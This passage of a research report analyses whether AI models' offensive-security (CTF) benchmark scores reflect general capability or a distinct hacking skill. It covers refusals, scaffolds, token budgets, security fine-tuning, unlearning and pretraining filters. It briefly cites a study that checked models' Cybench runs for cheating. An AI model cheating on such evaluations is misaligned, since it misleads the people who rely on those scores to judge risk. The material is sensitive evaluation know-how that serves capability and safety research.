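|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 50 | 35 | 35 |
| 3 | 60 | 50 | 35 |
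| 4 | 70 | 65 | 65 |
| 5 | 80 | 80 | 56 |

Without refusals, the correlation between the general and CTF scores is 1. To calculate it with refusals, subtract each column's mean from its scores, multiply the paired differences and add them up, which gives 1,020. The squared differences add up to 1,000 for the general scores and 1,306.8 for the CTF scores, so the correlation is

1,020 / √(1,000 × 1,306.8) = 0.89.

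Squaring 0.89 gives about 0.8, so about a fifth of the variance in CTF scores now appears to be unique. Rerunning the test wouldn't remove this unique variance if the two models kept refusing at the same rate.

If the same two models also refused 30% of the tasks in a second CTF set, the two sets would correlate at 1, although their correlations with general capability predict only 0.89 × 0.89 = 0.80. Refusals would cause the extra 0.20, but it would look like a cyber factor and seem to confirm that the models differ in security skill. Adding coding benchmarks would not remove it, because models rarely refuse ordinary programming tasks.

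Refusals lower the correlation more when models are close in ability. If the CTF scores without refusals ran from 50% to 70% instead of 20% to 80%, the same refusals by models 3 and 5 would reduce the correlation from 1 to 0.15. The strongest models in a given month are often that close, and developers also have the most reason to restrict them.

### Scaffolds and tools

*Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks* provides the most direct evidence on tools. It tested ten models on all 200 challenges in NYU CTF Bench. Moving the agents from Ubuntu, an ordinary version of Linux, to a Kali Linux set-up with more than 100 security tools raised the success rate by 9.5 percentage points. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 59% of the challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro came second with 52%. The gap between them is smaller than the gain from changing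 the environment, so comparing results from different environments could rank the two models in the wrong order.

The study also found that scores partly reflect how well each model works with the agent's tools and programming interface. This ability varies between models, so it can produce residuals even when all of them run in the same environment. Automatically written prompts and tips for each puzzle category often lowered scores once the agents had good tools.

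The format a model must use for its commands can matter just as much. In the *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)*, GPT-4o's completion rate was 24.7 percentage points higher when it wrote commands in XML instead of JSON. The rates for Claude 3 Opus and Qwen 2 72B changed much less. These models are old, but this is the same problem that pipeline faults cause in knowledge tests.

A larger exercise, published by several national AI safety institutes in January 2026, found smaller effects. The institutes tested two unnamed open models on Cybench and InterCode-CTF, with ten attempts per task. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that neither rewording the prompt nor removing a single tool had a significant effect. The agents usually found simple ways to do without the missing tool.

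Temperature controls how random a model's output is. When the institutes raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, one model's average InterCode-CTF score fell by about 39%, while the other's changed little. Testing both models at the same temperature could therefore favour one of them.

Faults in the test environment were also unevenly spread between the two models. A keyword search found signs of them in 40% of one model's failed attempts on InterCode-CTF and 13% of the other's. One task's instructions misnamed a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Seah and colleagues point out that the affected tasks were still solvable and a better model would probably have solved them. If so, these faults partly test general resourcefulness and could raise a benchmark's loading on the general factor.

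Kassianik and colleagues took away all the tools and gave models only the BOTS questions, with no logs to search. GPT-5.5 still earned 55% of the points and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, but Fable 5 earned only 15%. BOTS has been public since 2017, so some models may remember the answers.

### Attempts and token budgets

Published scores for the same benchmark often come from different numbers of attempts. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists values of k ranging from 3 for the original Cybench study to 30 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 12 for OpenAI's o3.

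Suppose one model has a 10% chance of solving any task on each attempt, and a better one has a 30% chance. The weaker model solves 1 − 0.9³⁰ = 96% of the tasks with 30 attempts, while the better one solves 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83% with five. Real benchmarks include tasks that a model never solves, so extra attempts usually add less than this, but they can still reverse a ranking.

The tasks also differ. Anthropic's Cybench results cover 35 puzzles, Kassianik and colleagues used 39, and the institutes used 40. Wei and colleagues kept 90 of InterCode-CTF's 100 tasks after removing those they judged unsolvable, while the institutes used 79. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports results on its own selection of more than 100 public CTF challenges, excluding high-school-level ones, and describes its scores as probable lower bounds.

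Wei and colleagues measured how much a small budget could improve one model, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B. The model solved 58% of 36 InterCode-CTF tasks on a single attempt. They raised its success rate to above 81% for less than $36, using eight hours of computing on one high-end chip. The most effective method was to have the model revise its own instructions after each failure. Part of the gain came from counting a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. Repeated attempts would not be possible against a real system that locks an attacker out after a mistake.

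Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million per attempt had a negligible effect on the two models in the institutes' exercise. Most of the benefit from additional tokens came before 1 million. One model often gave up early, while the other kept repeating plans that had already failed.

Repeated attempts were more informative, because they showed how much chance affects a score. One of the two models solved 45 of the 79 InterCode-CTF tasks on some attempts but not others. If it had a 50% chance of success on each of those tasks, the score from a single run would have a standard error of √(45 × 0.25) / 79 = 4.2 percentage points. Averaging ten runs would reduce this to 1.3 points. The true errors are smaller, because the model's success rate on many of these tasks was far from 50%.

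Newer models make better use of large token budgets. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and Irregular found that models released since November 2025 could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. About 8% of AISI's tasks went unsolved until the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no plateau in performance on simulated networks as budgets increased.

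The benefit of a larger budget varies by model and task. Kassianik and colleagues compared results at $0.80 per attempt with those at the full budget. On Cybench, a hacking test, the full budget raised Claude Opus 4.8's score by 18.8 points, DeepSeek v4 Flash's by 10.3 and GPT-5.5's by 2.6. On BOTS, a defensive test, the gains were 2.6, 0 and 6.9 points, respectively. Opus 4.8 trails GPT-5.5 on Cybench by 36 points at $0.80 and by 20 at the full budget, but it outscores GPT-5.5 on BOTS at both budgets.

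Whether a budget is set in dollars or tokens also affects which models it favours. A dollar cap favours cheap models, which can afford more steps. DeepSeek v4 Flash averaged 145 tool calls per Cybench attempt and Opus 4.8 averaged 24. A token cap instead favours models that reason briefly. A loading study would have to choose one cap and ideally check whether the other gives a similar answer.

Researchers also need to choose token budgets carefully for general benchmarks. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on two software benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark without tools, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. If researchers gave models a large budget for software tasks and a small one for hacking, a model that needs many tokens would seem particularly weak at security.

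### When the newest models get the most help

Uneven testing can also raise a correlation. Developers have a strong reason to test a new model thoroughly, while their older models keep the scores they had at release. The next five invented models differ in hacking skill for reasons unrelated to general capability. Their developers put more effort into testing each successive model, which adds 5 points to the measured score per generation.

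| Model, oldest to newest | General score | CTF score with equal effort | Extra points | Reported CTF score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 5 | 55 |
| 3 | 60 | 35 | 10 | 45 |
| 4 | 70 | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| 5 | 80 | 50 | 20 | 70 |

The correlation between general and CTF scores is 0.65 with equal effort and 0.86 in the reported scores. The unexplained share of variance falls from 58% to 26%, so more than half of the apparent security-specific variance disappears even though the models' skills are the same. Because the extra effort increases with release date, adjusting for date would remove some of this error, but it would also remove real progress.

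A larger budget for every model can also raise the correlation, and this increase may be genuine. AISI found that the trend in cyber time horizons over the past year is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million, because newer models gain more from the extra tokens. Suppose that a CTF benchmark has a loading of 0.80 with a small budget, and that a larger budget doubles the effect of general capability on scores without changing the other variation. The ratio of general to unique spread rises from 0.80 / 0.60 = 1.33 to 2.67, and the loading becomes 2.67 / √(1 + 2.67²) = 0.94. Both loadings are correct, because a small budget tests what a model can do quickly, while a large one also tests whether it can stay on track during a long attempt.

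### Which datasets have the right controls

A loading study should run every model in one scaffold that they can all use properly, with the same tasks, budget and number of attempts. It also needs access to models that won't refuse the tasks, and general benchmark scores for the same models under similar conditions. Each dataset below has some of these controls.

*Every Model Cheats* (2026) ran 22 models on the same 23 Cybench puzzles with three different prompts and checked every run for cheating. It excluded one set of runs because Grok 4.20 had stopped without making a real attempt. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) combined AISI's private CTF results with new tests in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge.

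| Dataset | Models | Security tasks | Shared conditions | Main weakness for a loading study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kassianik and colleagues | 16 | 39 puzzles and 31 defensive questions | one agent design, mostly equal dollar caps | refusals, and no general benchmarks |
| *Every Model Cheats* | 22 | 23 puzzles | same tasks and prompts | few puzzles, all of medium difficulty |
| *Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks* | 10 | 200 puzzles | one agent framework | some models fit the tools better than others |
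| Stanford AIMS Lab | 15 submissions | 400 items | same benchmark | submitters can use different agents |
| Shi and colleagues | 8 | CyberGym | the same benchmarks and two scaffolds per model | few models |
| McFadyen and colleagues | 10 | 71 puzzles and one simulated network | near-identical scaffold, 50 million tokens per puzzle | only four models have general scores as well |

Refusals are the hardest problem to avoid because outside researchers can't switch off a developer's filters. Researchers could study only models that rarely refuse, such as the two DeepSeek models, which refused none of their Cybench attempts. But this would exclude some of the strongest closed models and narrow the range of capability, which lowers correlations.

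The data from McFadyen and colleagues come closest to the right design because the general and security tests used nearly the same protocol. But only four models were run on both sets of tests, so an observed correlation of 0.90 would have a 95% interval from −0.45 to 1.00. With all 12 models in the study, the same correlation would have an interval from 0.67 to 0.97. Most of the work needed to include all 12 would be running the general benchmarks on six models that have only been run on the security tests.

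## Experiments that train or remove security skill alone

A high loading fits both the deep and the contingent explanation of the general factor, so it does not show whether a developer could change a model's security skill without changing its other skills.

Suppose that a CTF score is the average of a model's coding skill and its security knowledge, each scored from 0 to 100, and that developers always train both to the same level. Five models with coding skills of 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 then have CTF scores of 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80. Coding and CTF scores correlate at 1, which leaves no specific variance. But removing the strongest model's security knowledge would cut its CTF score from 80 to 40 without affecting its coding. The five models would also get these scores if CTF scores depended on coding skill alone, but then removing security knowledge would not change them.

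Factor analysis can't distinguish between these two cases because both produce the same score matrix. An experiment can tell them apart by changing one model's security training and measuring its security and general scores before and after. Most published experiments measure only one of these scores well.

### Training on hacking puzzles

Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber-Zero*, further trained several open models on simulated attempts at CTF puzzles, leaving out material from the competitions that supply the test puzzles. On NYU CTF Bench, Qwen3-14B's success rate, measured over repeated attempts, rose from 2.0% to 7.7%. In a separate run without random sampling, the number of puzzles it solved rose from 5 to 19 out of 192, an increase too large to attribute to chance.

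The table combines 323 puzzles from NYU CTF Bench, InterCode-CTF and Cybench. The SWE-agent-LM models are versions of Qwen2.5 that other researchers had trained to fix software bugs.

| Model | Puzzles solved before | Puzzles solved after | Attempts stuck in a loop before | Attempts stuck in a loop after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3% | 23.2% | 46.4% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.1% | 29.1% | 22.5% | 10.6% |
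| Qwen3-32B | 22.0% | 33.4% | 17.4% | 7.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.8% | 16.8% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 23.2% | 27.9% | – | – |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | 0% | 16.7% | – | – |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 12.7% | 26.3% | – | – |

After security training, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 solved slightly more puzzles than the 32-billion-parameter version without it. If the trained models' general scores stayed the same, the models would have large positive residuals. But Zhuo and colleagues ran only CTF benchmarks, so their results don't show whether the models improved at security specifically or at agent work in general.

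Much of the gain seems to have come from better agent work, since training more than halved the rate at which all three Qwen3 models got stuck in loops. A model counts as stuck when it repeats the same action three times in a row, which is a problem on any long task. Exposure to security material was not enough to raise the score. When Zhuo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on tidier simulated solutions with little trial and error, it got stuck in 73.5% of its InterCode-CTF attempts, and its score on that benchmark fell from 41.8% to 25.3%.

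The bug-fixing models had been trained on a different skill. Before security training, both did much worse than the ordinary Qwen2.5 models of the same size, and Zhuo and colleagues conclude that software-engineering skills do not transfer to security. But after security training, the two 7-billion-parameter models scored almost the same (16.7% and 16.8%), and the two larger ones were within two points of each other. If bug-fixing practice had destroyed hacking skill, the gap would probably have lasted longer. A simpler and more likely explanation is that the bug-fixing models had become bad at following instructions in an unfamiliar scaffold, a fault that Zhuo and colleagues found when they read the smaller model's attempts.

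Learning to fix bugs gave these models no advantage at hacking, even though bug-fixing and Cybench scores have a correlation of 0.89 in Pimpale and colleagues' data. Two skills can therefore be closely correlated across released models even when training one does little for the other. The comparison is imperfect because the bug-fixing models started from the coding version of Qwen2.5 and the ordinary models did not.

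### A smaller gain in a stronger model

OpenAI ran a similar experiment before it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, to find out how dangerous someone else could make the model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained a near-final version on 264 CTF challenges and tested it on harder, professional-level ones. The trained version's score was slightly higher but within the original model's confidence interval. On five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it had hints. Other ways of improving performance added at most four percentage points.

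Refusals can't explain the small gain, because the original model never refused these tasks. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the remaining failures to weak general agent skills. The model managed its time badly, misused tools, ignored hints and gave up on promising approaches too early. The researchers were not surprised that security training added little, because the model had already had extensive agent training.

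These results are consistent with those of Zhuo and colleagues if CTF training mainly teaches a model to be a competent agent. The Qwen models were poor agents and had a lot to gain, while gpt-oss had already learned most of what such training teaches.

The amount of training data could also account for the difference. Zhuo and colleagues used 4,610 challenges, about 17 times OpenAI's 264. When they used a tenth of theirs, Qwen3-14B scored 58.2% on InterCode-CTF, slightly below its score of 60.4% before training. OpenAI's challenges may have been too few, although it used a different training method. Wallace and colleagues themselves describe their data as small and incomplete, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software.

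### Security specialists and their general scores

Models sold or released as security specialists could provide the same kind of evidence, but only if they are compared with the models they were built from. Berriche and colleagues tested four specialists without their base models, so we can't tell how much of RedSage-Qwen3's lead on weakness matching came from its security training and how much it inherited from Qwen3.

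The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) gives security and general scores for a security model before and after its last training stage, which rewarded good reasoning.

| Test | What it measures | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| CTI-Bench, weakness matching | security analysis | +5.8 |
| CTI-Bench, attack techniques | security analysis | +9.7 |
| SecEval | security knowledge | +0.5 |
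| MMLU, security questions | security knowledge | −2.4 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | combining facts from several articles | +36.1 |
| HotpotQA | combining facts from several articles | +45.1 |

This stage improved general reasoning far more than security, and security knowledge barely changed. The two largest gains are suspiciously large for an 8-billion-parameter model. Earlier training may have damaged the model's ability to answer in the expected format, and the final stage may have restored it. Either way, the comparison covers only the final stage, so it can't show how security training as a whole affected the model's general ability.

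Security training can also help with ordinary programming. *SecureVibe* (2026) trained models to write code with fewer vulnerabilities, and their scores rose on SWE-bench Verified as well as on two secure-coding benchmarks that were not part of the training. The training involved planning and testing changes to real software, which is useful practice for any programmer. Secure coding is a defensive skill, though, and the models might be no better at building exploits.

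*Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) found that its cybersecurity models kept most of their base models' performance on a test of how often a model avoids insecure code. This test doesn't measure how well the models can program.

### Removing security knowledge from a finished model

Unlearning is further training that tries to remove particular knowledge from a model. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known early experiment on security knowledge, which removed hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge together from two open models. The models are now old, but the paper reports separate scores for computer science, which many later studies do not.

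| Test | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | 42.9% | 24.9% | 45.8% | 29.2% |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.5% | 57.0% | 72.9% | 69.0% |
| MMLU, college computer science | 50.0% | 47.0% | 67.0% | 52.0% |
| MMLU, computer security | 63.0% | 50.0% | 84.0% | 46.0% |

WMDP-Cyber scores correlate highly with general capability across models, but unlearning reduced Zephyr's WMDP-Cyber score to the level of guessing while lowering its MMLU score by only 1.5 points.

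Scores fell more in subjects closer to hacking. Guessing earns 25% on all four tests, so the points above 25% are a better measure of what a model knows. By that measure, Yi-34B lost 80% of its WMDP-Cyber knowledge, 64% of its computer-security knowledge, 36% of its college computer science and 8% of its MMLU knowledge overall. Li and colleagues conclude that their method preserves general computer science, but they base this on Zephyr, and Yi's 15-point drop in college computer science is probably too large to be chance. They removed biology knowledge at the same time, so some of the losses may not come from removing security knowledge.

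An overall MMLU score is a poor check for this kind of damage. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, and 100 of them are about computer security. If a model's accuracy on those 100 fell by 38 points, as Yi's did, its overall score would fall by less than 0.3 points. *ICCU* (2026) uses this overall score to check whether unlearning has harmed a model. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) also relies on MMLU, and combines biology and cybersecurity into one measure of forgetting. Neither check involves writing code, so a model could pass either one and still be a worse programmer.

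A WMDP-Cyber score of 25% may even be too low, because a model that forgot everything dangerous and nothing else should still answer the harmless questions as well as before. If these make up 20 in every 128, as in the review reported in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, the ideal score for Zephyr, which started at 42.9%, is

(108 × 0.25 + 20 × 0.429) / 128 = 0.28.

Its actual score of 24.9% suggests that it also lost some harmless knowledge. The 28% is probably too low, because Zephyr may have been better at these mostly basic questions than at the rest.

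Li and colleagues also found that further training on security text restored a similar model's WMDP-Cyber score. The knowledge may still have been in the model, or the new text may have taught it again. Because WMDP is a multiple-choice test, none of these results show how unlearning would affect a model's ability to solve CTF puzzles.

### Leaving security text out of training

A developer can also filter security text out of the data before training. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, come closest to testing whether this leaves coding skill intact. They trained models with 800 million parameters on web text, research papers and computer code, plus four categories that they could leave out: cybersecurity papers, virology, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, a little-used programming language. They kept mainstream code in the training data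 throughout.

They measured loss, which is how badly a model predicts unseen text, and converted it into a fraction of the unfiltered model's training. A value of 0.85 means that a model predicts a given kind of text as well as the unfiltered model did after 85% of its training. The filtered models averaged 0.99 on the kinds of text they were still trained on, which were web text, papers and mainstream code. They were clearly worse on the fields removed from their training data. That gap widened with size in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, while performance on the retained text stayed close to normal.

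Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn the general structure of language, which they can get from any text, whereas larger models learn more field-specific knowledge. If so, filtering should work better on larger models, provided that hacking depends on such knowledge.

That last condition is uncertain. Roland and colleagues did not run any CTF puzzles, and their published averages combine cybersecurity with the other three fields. Code makes up only part of the retained text, so a 0.99 average could hide some damage to performance on code. The cybersecurity text consisted of research papers, whereas much practical hacking knowledge is in source code, manuals and puzzle solutions. Roland and colleagues warn that separating two skills cleanly may be impossible when the unwanted one overlaps heavily with one the developer wants to keep. Hacking and programming may well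 overlap that heavily.

Filtering also requires the developer to recognise the text that should be removed. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of their data, unlabelled security papers stayed in the training set, and the filtered models reached 0.85 on the fields they were supposed to lack. Models with a different design, which directs each field into a part of the network that the developer can switch off, reached only 0.60. Security advice is scattered through ordinary programming sites, so a real filter would miss some of it.

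Other filtering studies cover subjects outside security. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered biology text from the training data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, and *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) suppressed medical knowledge during training. Both found that the removed knowledge was hard to restore. These results can't be assumed to apply to hacking, because a model that forgets virology can still program well, and a model that programs well might work out a software flaw from the code itself.

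### Where developers think the skill comes from

Developers mostly describe hacking ability as a by-product of other skills. Meta bases its cybersecurity evaluation on the premise that models with strong coding skills may also be able to automate security tasks. Anthropic gives a similar account of Claude Opus 5, which had no specific cyber training.

These are informed opinions, since developers know what they trained their models on. But even without specific cyber training, a model's training data still includes security text, and may include programming tasks that involve vulnerabilities. Anthropic's statement means that Opus 5 didn't need a separate training effort to reach its level of cyber skill, but it might not have reached that level without any security material.

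Opus 5 is worse than Claude Mythos 5 at building exploits, and the cause is also unclear. Mythos 5 may have had more security training, or the two models may differ in size or in some general ability that other evaluations miss. A developer could settle this by publishing a model's general and security scores from just before and just after its security training.

### What a loading implies for filtering

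Filtering would look more promising if security benchmarks had specific variance that recurred on new tasks, because some models would already be better or worse at security than their general capability implies. The developer would still have to check that the variance reflected skill rather than refusals, which produce the same pattern. Filtering might still work without any specific variance, as it would for the first set of invented models in this section.

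The size of the specific variance doesn't show how far an experiment could move the score. In the earlier bifactor example, a CTF benchmark has a loading of 0.30 on a cyber factor. If CTF scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a model one standard deviation above average on that factor gains only 0.30 × 20 = 6 points. Zhuo and colleagues raised the Qwen3 models' InterCode-CTF scores by 13 to 23 points. Experiments can have larger effects because they can vary training much more than developers have.

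Removing a skill could be harder than adding one. Wallace and colleagues let their trained model search the web, with sites containing solutions blocked, and the search results helped in only 4% of cases. The model evidently wasn't held back by missing facts, so removing a few facts might not hurt its performance much. But it had already learned from a great deal of security text, and a model that had never seen any might depend on searches far more.

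A direct test would train two models on the same data, but with the security text removed for one, and then run both on CTF puzzles and on coding, agent and mathematics benchmarks. The models would have to be big enough to solve some of the puzzles. Qwen3-8B solved 13% without special training, so about 8 billion parameters might be enough. That is not much larger than the biggest model Roland and colleagues trained.
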